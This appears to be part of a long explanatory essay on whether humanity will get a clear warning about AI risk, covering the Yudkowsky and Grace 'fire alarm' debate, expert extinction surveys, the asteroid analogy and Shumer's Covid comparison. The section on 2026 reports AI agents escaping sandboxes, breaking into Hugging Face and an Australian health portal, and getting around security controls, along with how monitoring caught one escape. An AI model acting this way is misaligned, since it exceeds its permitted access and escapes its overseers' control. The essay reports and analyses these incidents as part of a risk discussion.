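If Yudkowsky is right, the lack of an alarm does most harm to precautions that people can only take together, such as laws and treaties, because many people must agree before these can begin. A few researchers don't need an alarm to study how to control AI, since they can do it while everyone else thinks they are wasting their time.

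His conclusion also leaves open how much people should do when the evidence is ambiguous. Most smells of smoke come from something harmless, such as burnt toast, and false alarms have downsides too.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace answered Yudkowsky in a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, the research project she leads. She agreed that fear of other people's judgement makes groups react too slowly to danger, but she did not think that fire alarms solve this problem, or that people usually need anything like an alarm before they act.

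#### What fire alarms do

In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and several became more and more nervous. They moved quickly once someone in a warden's vest told them to leave.

A controlled experiment at Brown University supports Grace here. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, 150 people took part in what they thought was a study of attention, half in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Ten minutes into the task, a fire alarm went off. Of the participants who were alone, 26 out of 50 walked to the exit. That number rose to 38 out of 50 when a companion got up and left, and fell to 9 out of 50 when the companion glanced at the alarm and carried on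 working.

The experiment also gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. People with a calm companion did not rate the danger reliably lower than the others did, which suggests that some of them stayed for social reasons and not because they felt safe. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and the difference was close to statistical significance.

Grace also found a logical problem with the idea that alarms create common knowledge. People know that alarms sometimes fail to make leaving acceptable, so someone who hears one can't be sure that everyone else thinks it is fine to go, and without that certainty there is no common knowledge.

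Grace thought that alarms work in several more ordinary ways:

- They wake people up, or warn those who are too far away to see the smoke.
- They give a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement.
- They have authority behind them, so that anyone who stays may have to argue with the fire brigade.
- They are painfully loud, which gives even fearless people a reason to go outside.

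Most of these can happen gradually. Someone who is worried about AI but afraid of seeming silly can cite a survey in which the typical researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. This won't make everyone act at once, as a fire alarm might, but it makes the worry a little easier to express.

Grace's most practical point on the list is that people build fire alarms. A university official writes an evacuation rule months before any fire, when nobody will think they are panicking. Grace suggested doing the same for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance, agreeing on how to respond when each is reached, and giving someone the authority to halt a project.

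#### How groups start to act

Grace described a more familiar pattern. One person asks whether anybody else can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. At each step people show slightly more concern if others took the last remark well, or make a joke and drop the subject if they didn't. Once somebody leaves, the next person can follow more easily, and those who have left begin to support each other. By then the people outside may be afraid of looking complacent to their friends, while those inside are still afraid of looking scared.

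She was not sure that fear of seeming frightened was the main obstacle. She would find it nearly as hard to walk out of a room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, or to tell a large group heading for a Japanese restaurant that she would prefer an Italian one. Perhaps leaving feels like asking everyone to follow, and people dread being ignored. Groups may also judge some dangers better than individuals do, since the students who stayed in the smoke were right that they were in no danger.

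#### Ozone, DNA and the bomb

Grace then looked for a decisive moment in other risks and found few. The closest she found for the ozone layer was a 1976 report in which the US National Academy of Sciences said the evidence strongly supported the theory that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, were destroying ozone. Several countries then banned some uses of them. But a smaller group of scientists had already been worried enough to investigate, like the person who gets up to look for the fire. Governments also signed a first, weak treaty on ozone in March 1985, two months before scientists published their discovery of the hole over Antarctica, and agreed to binding cuts in 1987.

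The caution over recombinant DNA that led to Asilomar began with a few people who objected to particular experiments, and some scientists opposed this caution to the end. Concern about Covid came in waves, and people never agreed on how careful to be. The bombing of Hiroshima was perhaps the clearest signal in history that a technology was dangerous, but three days later Japan had not surrendered and the United States bombed Nagasaki. Grace admitted that she knew some of these cases only from quick reading.

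These cases are good evidence that people can take precautions without an alarm, but weaker evidence that they will do so in time. The biologists could stop their own experiments, chemical companies could find substitutes for CFCs, and in both cases people had years to argue. A supporter of Yudkowsky could accept nearly everything Grace says about how groups act and still reply that the process is too slow for a danger that needs long preparation. Covid would be the obvious example, since it spread around the world while people were still comparing impressions.

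Grace advised correcting for the bias without giving up on evidence. The absence of an alarm is a reason to check whether embarrassment is making people too calm, but not to assume that every smell means a fire.

### Whether 2026 was an alarm

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models gained internet access during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped a training environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Models made by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had also been involved in breaches in the preceding months.

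OpenAI responded by pausing training with tools on its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model responsible. This was its second training pause. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements OpenAI had made after July were insufficient.

#### Inside the company

OpenAI had a literal alarm in September, and it worked. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected the escape after about 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours. In some other cases, an agent had got out but failed to find what it was looking for, and OpenAI had taken that failure as a sign that the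 agent had never got out.

Embarrassment does not seem to have caused the delay. There was no rule, made in advance, to turn a warning into an action, which is the part of a fire alarm that Grace emphasised. Mediafax reports that the delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures for stepping in.

#### Other companies

Among the heads of AI companies, the July incident came closest to working as Yudkowsky's kind of alarm. Dario Amodei cited it among his reasons for calling on the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon endorsed the call. Each could now say publicly, without being alone, that AI was moving too fast. Amodei's role resembles that of the companion in the Brown experiment who gets up first.

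People can agree that it is time to leave and still not leave. Nobody in the smoke-filled room gained anything by staying longest, but, as Russell pointed out, an AI company that slows down alone may be overtaken. This difference makes the problem harder than Yudkowsky's version, because companies would still be competing even if nobody were embarrassed to react.

#### Governments and the public

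Governments could react only to incidents they had heard about. On 18 June an OpenAI agent looking for figures on drug spending got into an Australian government health portal without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. The authorities said the agent had not reached anyone's personal data. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations that its agents had got around security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways. Those organisations relied on the company that had caused the problem to warn them about it.

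The incidents drew attention beyond specialists after the September escape became public. Altman had appeared before the UN Security Council, and The Straits Times describes a global debate about whether AI needs more regulation. Most Americans told pollsters that month that they were worried about human survival, yet AI remained well down voters' lists of priorities in the autumn. If the public heard an alarm, most people seem to have noticed it and carried on, like the subjects who kept filling in questionnaires in the smoke-filled room, although few had been told what they could do.

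#### Which account fits better

Yudkowsky expected that, until the end, people would fear looking foolish if they said advanced AI was close. By September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so fear of ridicule can no longer explain much of the inaction. He could reply that the end is now near, since he allowed for agreement at the last moment, and he may be right, but nobody can check that until afterwards.

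He was more successful in predicting that the evidence would stay open to argument. One person can see the September escape as a system getting around restrictions to finish its task, while another sees a faulty network setting and a harmless question about France. Forecasts have not converged either, as Ord's range of 3 to 100 years shows.

Grace's account of gradually rising concern fits the order of events better: a break-in, a public call from one company head, quick support from his rivals, and then a wider argument. It gives no estimate of how long the later steps take. Her other proposal, to build alarms in advance, is easier to carry out when one organisation is in charge. OpenAI can decide when to stop one of its own training runs, but deciding when the whole industry should stop would also involve rivals and governments, and they have not yet agreed on which warning signs would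 justify stopping.

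## The asteroid and the one-in-ten chance of extinction

People who see no clear alarm in the events of 2026 can still ask how likely experts think a catastrophe is. Max Tegmark, one of the physicists behind the alien-message analogy, used experts' estimates in another warning analogy. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asked readers of Time to suppose that astronomers had found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. You might expect humanity to rush to deflect it. Half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, he wrote, but the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation.

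Tegmark took the analogy from *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire about climate change in which scientists find a comet heading for Earth and lose the public's attention to celebrity gossip and lobbyists. He thought it fitted AI even better. It fits worse in one respect, because Tegmark's 10% figure came from a questionnaire, while the film's scientists have measured the comet's path and put the chance of impact at 99.78%, which makes ignoring them plainly absurd.

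Tegmark's essay presents people's excuses about AI as if they were about the asteroid. "It won't hit us for a long time" is his heading for Andrew Ng's remark about Mars. Other excuses are that the asteroid is too valuable to deflect, and that it should hit the United States first. These two make sense only for something people are building, not for an asteroid. In the essay, deflecting the asteroid also includes delaying AI, since Tegmark argued that researchers needed more time and complained that AI companies had not agreed to a six-month pause.

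### The doubtful plane

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against the harms of social media and AI at the Center for Humane Technology, used the same statistic that spring. In an article with Yuval Noah Harari, they asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.

As with Hinton's bus, the right choice seems obvious and easy, which makes the plane analogy more persuasive than the asteroid one. It also makes the experts seem more authoritative than they were. Engineers know the plane they built and can draw on test results and the record of earlier planes. The survey respondents had published papers at academic conferences, but most of them were not building the most advanced AI systems.

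The plane analogy fits the warnings of September 2026 better. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares them to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The warning came from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, so he is like an engineer who works on the plane. But his is only one estimate, and it doesn't show what half of the engineers think.

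### Where the number came from

The statistic comes from Katja Grace's surveys for AI Impacts. In the summer of 2022, her team wrote to about 4,300 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. To fit in more questions, the team showed many of them to only a random part of the sample. One group of 149 people gave the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another 162 gave the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. The median was 5% in the first group and 10% in the second. The claim about "half of AI researchers" comes from the second figure.

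The team repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. They wrote to about 20,000 people, offered payment, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results for four versions of the question.

| What the 2023 respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
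|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same from AI advances in general, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the question about loss of control got higher answers in both years. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, and in 2023 the gap was small enough that chance might explain it. Still, whether "half" of researchers see a 10% risk depends on which question is used, since the same survey gives 38% for one and 51% for the other.

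### The criticism

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 81 people had given a figure of 10% or more in 2022. That was half of the 162 who answered the question about control. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, reported Mitchell's count in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She called it quite a stretch to turn 81 people, some of them students, into half of all AI researchers. She also objected that "disempowerment" was vague, that the questions had no time limit, and that organisations already worried about AI had funded the project. She wanted Time to correct Tegmark's essay.

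Mitchell's figure of 81 people is correct, but the result does not depend on them alone. The 162 people were a random subset of the 738, so they can represent the whole group fairly well. The broader question about extremely bad outcomes also got 559 answers in 2022, and 48% of those gave a probability of at least 10%.

Nonresponse is a bigger problem. If half of the 17% who replied saw a risk of at least 10%, they made up about 8% of the people invited. The true share among everyone invited could have been anywhere from 8% to 92%, depending on what the others thought. Grace responds to this problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have based their decision to take part on their views about extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought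 to smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

This last check is good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. It also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Their experience with training neural networks helps them predict what the next one will do, but less obviously whether civilisation will survive it.

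Grace also accepts the criticism that respondents may have been thinking of something other than literal extinction, and there is some evidence that many were. Tegmark's essay left out the words about disempowerment, and people still leave them out. In November 2026 a MIRI researcher described the researchers' median view as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He also added the condition "if we keep building it", although the survey did not tell respondents to assume that nobody would slow down.

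Weiss-Blatt also made the familiar complaint that discussing superintelligence distracts from present problems. Tegmark had already written in his essay that he supported more work on those problems, but thought that keeping quiet about superintelligence for their sake was like refusing to discuss an incoming asteroid because it distracts from climate change. This reply works only for readers who already accept that the threat is real, and not for a critic who doubts the one-in-ten figure. To answer that critic, Tegmark needed to explain that the figure came from about half of those who answered one version of the survey question, and that five out of six people in the sample had not replied.

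### The newest survey

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team received replies from 2,052 of 19,874 addresses (10%) and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake. The median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment had risen from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

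Tegmark's "half" therefore describes the respondents better now than when he wrote it. But the team asked the questions in December 2024, long before AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

Newer polls are much smaller. In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number.

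Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry when asked an open question. Like the voters who rank AI low, researchers who named something else could still give extinction a 5% chance.

### How astronomers handled a real asteroid

Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 at the end of 2024 and soon saw that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was between 130 and 300 feet across, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to end civilisation. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the chance of impact reached 2.3% in early February 2025 and 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and to 0.004%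 within a week of the peak.

Astronomers used the same method throughout, though a newspaper reader could easily have thought they were changing their minds. They calculate all the orbits that fit their observations and see what share of them hit Earth. New observations rule out some orbits, so the range of possible positions shrinks while Earth stays the same size.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long when it crosses Earth's path, and Earth takes up 13,000 kilometres of that line. The chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. There is a 60% chance that Earth is no longer on it and the danger has gone, and a 40% chance that Earth is still there, in which case the odds rise to 3.25%. If the line shrinks again to 100,000 kilometres, they either rise to 13% or drop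 to zero. The odds keep rising until the day Earth falls off the line. (Real odds fall in steps, because positions near the edge of the range are possible but unlikely.)

An asteroid's estimated odds of impact often rise even when it will miss. A rise is also no reason to expect another, because the current estimate already averages over everything later observations might show. Of 100 asteroids with odds of 3%, about 3 will hit.

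The Torino scale, developed by the planetary scientist Richard Binzel, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of an impact with the damage it would do. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3. The official wording for that level is that new observations will most likely bring the object down to level 0, but that the public should pay attention if the encounter is less than ten years away. In Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, Binzel said it was "perfectly natural" for the odds to rise and fall. As its rating fell, the asteroid passed through level 1, which means that there is no cause for public concern.

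Tegmark's asteroid would be at level 6 or 7, the levels for a large object that might cause a global catastrophe. At these levels, governments should make contingency plans and, at level 7, urgently find out whether the object will hit. So he was right that a 10% chance would count as a reason to act. The scale is also the kind of pre-agreed alarm that Grace wants for AI.

#### How long a deflection takes

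Spacecraft can push an asteroid only very slightly, so they have to push it early. Changing its speed along its orbit by one centimetre per second shifts it by roughly 950 kilometres a year, because the change in speed also changes the time it takes to go round the sun. At that rate, moving it by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometres, takes nearly seven years. Building the spacecraft and flying it there also takes time. NASA's DART mission, which deliberately struck a small asteroid in September 2022, took about five years from the approval of its preliminary design to the impact. On these figures, a deflection needs something like 12 years in total, though a small asteroid or a stronger push would take less time. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs would weigh millions of times as much as 2024 YR4 and would need much more warning or a far more powerful method.

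People had less than eight years to prepare for a possible impact by 2024 YR4. After April 2025, astronomers would not have seen the asteroid again until about June 2028. If the odds of impact had still been 3% in April, waiting for certainty would have left four and a half years, less time than DART took. Governments would have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft for an asteroid that would probably miss. Even when the probability of a disaster has been measured, people may have to start preparing before they know whether it will happen.

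### Measured and judged probabilities

Astronomers calculated the 3.1% impact probability for 2024 YR4 from telescope measurements and laws of motion they had tested on thousands of other objects, so the result did not depend on how a question was worded. NASA and the European Space Agency assessed the risk separately, and their estimates peaked at 3.1% and 2.8%.

An expert's 10% estimate for AI risk is a judgement, with no equation or reference class behind it. Hinton thinks a 10% chance within a decade is not unreasonable, but he told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report that their 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of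 causing a catastrophe within five years, where a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A footnote explains that the figures summarise what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

Judgements also don't converge the way measurements do. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He concludes that a consensus is usually worth trusting, but that a field this divided gives outsiders little guidance.

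#### Reasons to discount a judged 10%

People's answers to such questions depend heavily on how they are asked. In one study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, a group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, as far as she knows, and that someone who means 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defense of the survey's median, but an asteroid's odds of hitting Earth don't depend on how someone asks about them.

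Forecasters with a good record are also much less worried. Karger's team asked 88 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well at predicting world events, to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts in the same study. The question was narrower than the one in Grace's surveys because it left out disempowerment. The superforecasters also earned their record on questions that were settled within a few years, so their accuracy may not carry over to a question about 2100.

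#### Reasons to take it as seriously

The researchers' estimate can be too low as well as too high, so distrusting it does not by itself make the risk small. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 10%, the median researcher's estimate, or 0.4%, the superforecasters' estimate. Your estimate should then be the average, 5.2%. To get below 1%, you would have to give the researchers' figure only about a 6% chance of being right. That may be justified, but it requires a good deal of confidence in the superforecasters.

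If your best estimate after accounting for all your doubts is still 5%, it should count for as much in a single decision as a 5% based on telescope observations. Grace makes a related point in her defence of the surveys. A government deciding whether to regulate a technology already relies on a guess about the future, and nobody can criticise that guess unless it is stated.

The two kinds of estimate differ more in how much is gained by waiting. A few more nights of observation settled whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, years before the possible impact date, whereas the median in Grace's surveys only moved from 5% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. Someone who would wait for better data on an asteroid therefore has less reason to wait on AI, even though the AI estimate is less reliable.

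Another difference makes the AI figure hard to use at all. An asteroid's odds are the chance of impact if nobody intervenes. But as one of Hanania's readers observed, a researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of causing extinction may be assuming that governments will step in. If so, the figure is low partly because the researcher expects other people to take the danger seriously, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason not to.

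Uncertainty about the number matters more for some policies than for others. Another of Hanania's readers argued that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, and should aim to reduce it a great deal. That is right for safety research, outside testing and agreed rules for stopping a training run, which would be worthwhile at either figure. It is less convincing for an expensive measure that would be worthwhile at 17% but not at 2%. Anyone who proposes such a measure needs better evidence than a survey median or the asteroid analogy.

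## February 2020 and the record of false alarms

Someone can accept a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe and still expect to see it coming in good time. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI writing company OthersideAI, challenged that expectation in an essay that drew more than 80 million views. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shortened version that Fortune printed, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. Shumer wrote that Covid had changed the entire world within about three weeks, and that he thought AI was now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger.

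### What Shumer predicted and advised

The essay was mostly about work. Shumer wrote that he could describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that needed no corrections. He said that lawyers, accountants and doctors were about to have the same experience, and that the people building the systems expected this within one to five years. He repeated Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time. He thought AI might be capable of massive disruption by the end of 2026, although the effects would take longer to spread through the economy.

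Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), the longer original, also used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* reports his extrapolation that AI would work independently for days at a time within a year, weeks within two years and months within three.

He told readers to pay $20 a month for the best AI model, spend an hour a day experimenting with it, build up savings, be careful about new debt and rethink the career advice they gave their children. These are all ways for individuals to prepare, and he did not suggest delaying the technology. He admitted that the advantage disappears once everyone has learned the tools, so much of the advice works only for people who move first. Paulo Carvão wrote in Forbes that the essay read at times like a sales pitch.

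Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone. According to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he argued that people had a right to know even if there was only "a small chance" that things would turn out as he expected. That argument is much easier to defend than his claim in the essay that he knew the next two to five years would be disorienting.

### Why exponential growth looks harmless

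Suppose weed in a pond doubles its area every day and fills the pond on day 30. It covers half the pond on day 29, about 3% on day 25 and 0.1% on day 20. Someone who visits on days 24 and 25 will see it grow from 1.6% to 3.1%. If they expect it to keep adding the same area each day, they will think they have two months left, when they have five days. If it takes a week to hire a crew and clear the pond, the owner has to start by day 23, when more than 99% of the water is still open.

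When a danger grows exponentially and preparation takes time, people have to start preparing while there is still almost no sign of it. The comparison with February 2020 relies on this pattern.

Psychologists have good evidence that people misjudge such growth. In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants a pollution index that rose from about 3 to 148 over five years and asked what it would be five years later. At the same growth rate, it would have reached about 22,000, but 90% of the participants gave less than half that figure. In 1978 Wagenaar and Timmers found that more data points did not help. Their paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the earlier answers with a simple model in which people behave as if the growth rate were less than a fifth of the real one. A person who fit this model and saw the pond on day 25 would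 expect weed to cover about 6% of it on day 30.

The pandemic let researchers test this on a real danger. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that in March 2020 Americans thought the virus was spreading at a roughly steady pace. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* explains that the participants knew the number of infections and the doubling time, and had to predict the next 15 days. Those who worked through the growth in smaller steps made smaller errors and were more willing to support social distancing. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) found that people also made smaller errors when they saw past cases as plain numbers instead of a graph.

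People can know about the bias and still show it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports an experiment in which 83% to 91% of the participants who predicted case numbers thought other people would guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Participants did better when the researchers described the growth by its doubling time instead of a daily percentage.

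#### Growth that stops

Expecting growth to slow is often sensible. Schonger and Sele (2021) point out in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most exponential growth eventually meets a limit, so an S-shaped curve may describe the long run better. A participant in 1975 who doubted that pollution would rise 150-fold in five years may have been thinking about real factories rather than making an arithmetic mistake.

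The technology broadcaster John Coogan disliked Shumer's comparison for this reason. His *AI Is Not Covid* argued that infections levelled off because a virus runs out of people to infect, and that AI would change society in a series of S-curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. But an S-curve looks exponential at first, and its limit is not reassuring if the harm is done before growth reaches it, as with the weed that stops growing only when it has filled the pond.

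With AI, it is also unclear what is growing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects that AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030, based on the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled about every seven months. The arithmetic is correct, since doubling every seven months means more than tripling every year. But a system that can do a task twice as long is not obviously twice as capable, and the paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world work.

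### A virus and a technology

Most of Shumer's critics agreed that AI was improving fast but objected to the comparison with a virus. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, wrote that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. He added that people did not need a 5,000-word essay to convince them Covid was real. That was true by April 2020, but many people still needed convincing in February, which is why Shumer chose that month.

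Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who work on technology policy for the Abundance Institute, made a different objection in *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), a reply that borrows Shumer's title. They pointed out that Shumer described AI as something a few hundred researchers were doing to everyone else, but also explained that he could build an app with a few sentences that anyone could have typed. They concluded that AI is a tool people direct, so nobody should hunker down as they would in an epidemic. They also argued that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions will frighten readers whatever the writer intends, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. They prefer laws protecting people's right to use AI and a tax credit for companies that train their staff.

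People direct tools but not viruses, and this real difference makes the situation less urgent for someone who can choose how to use AI. It is less reassuring when other people choose, as when a copywriter's clients replace her with a chatbot. Comparing AI to a tool also fits poorly with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone at the company telling them to.

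Nicolle Weeks, who writes about AI at work, made the most detailed case for slow change in *Fact checking AI claims*. Weeks pointed out that electricity took 50 years to transform manufacturing and the internet took more than 20 to have its effect. The bank Morgan Stanley took two years to move an AI assistant from a pilot to its financial advisers. In a 2026 survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, 56% of companies investing in AI had seen no return, and 12% had both higher revenue and lower costs.

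Weeks's timetable is closer to Shumer's than her criticism suggests. She cites OECD estimates of 12 to 24 months for software and customer service, three to five years for finance and legal research, and five to ten years or more for healthcare and education. The first two ranges fall within Shumer's one to five years.

Shumer can also reply that AI's capabilities can advance faster than firms adopt them, since he wrote that the effects would take time to spread. Slow adoption protects against some dangers more than others. An AI system cannot take an accountant's job until a firm buys it, connects it to the accounts and trusts the results, so slow adoption gives accountants time. But a system that can break into other companies' computers may do so from inside the laboratory that made it, before anyone else has adopted it. The critics' argument is therefore strong for employment and weak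 for the risks that worry Hinton, although a misbehaving system could do more damage if it were widely adopted.

### The essay ten months later

Shumer's forecast about capability has held up fairly well. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his first milestone was close. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin's review of the year, covers soaring AI revenue and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's continuing difficulty in running a business.

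Work that needs no corrections is still far from normal. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks are harder than building an app, but OpenAI also had some of the best models in the world. The success rate doubled in seven months, but it cannot double twice more because it cannot exceed 100%.

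Unemployment has not jumped as it did in 2020, when the American rate rose from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) puts the rate at 4.0% in November 2026, nine months after Shumer's essay, although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, out of more than a million U.S. layoffs in an ordinary month.

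These figures may miss some of the harm to beginners, because a firm can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off. Amodei's forecast also runs until early 2031, so it could still come true. But anyone who took the comparison literally and expected a shock within weeks was wrong.

### Which past alarms to count

Shumer could have chosen February 1976, when army doctors at Fort Dix in New Jersey discovered that a young soldier had died of a flu virus resembling the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The government vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and stopped in December after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. People remember February 2020 because that alarm was right, so it is little evidence by itself of how often such alarms are right.

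Estimating that requires a reference class chosen by a rule that ignores how the cases turned out. One example is the World Health Organization's declarations of international health emergencies. It made eight between 2009 and 2024, one each for swine flu, polio, Zika and Covid and two each for Ebola and mpox. Of the eight, only Covid changed daily life around the world. Most of the others were still real emergencies, and some might have been worse if nobody had responded.

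How often past warnings proved false can depend on which warnings are counted. The investor Sarah Guo said that everything from trains to electricity was once "considered the end of the world". Victorian doctors did worry that railway travel would drive passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear than extinction. If only warnings of human extinction are counted, every past warning has been false, but people could not have found otherwise, because nobody would be alive to count one that had come true.

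Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Four cases met this standard: the 1976 swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third scientists were still unsure.

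This shows that people often call an alarm false without good evidence, but it does not mean that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. Hansen and Tickner started from a list of alleged mistakes rather than all warnings, and they excluded fears that led to no regulation, such as the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. Cox (2007) also objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that their criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had shown any harm, for instance by treating a deliberately cautious regulatory assumption as fact.

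Reassuring predictions can also be checked against what happened. Ed Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic who published an annotated attack on Shumer's essay, said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company". Luu checked this claim in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2024 and again in 2025. Luu had earlier found that futurists' predictions were generally wrong as well.

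#### The millennium bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people now remember the Y2K bug as a panic over nothing.

The quiet New Year's Day could mean that the repairs had worked or that they had been unnecessary. The bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But many small businesses and some countries did little to prepare and had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. They may have benefited from other people's work, though, because when a software company fixed its product, every customer who updated got the fix.

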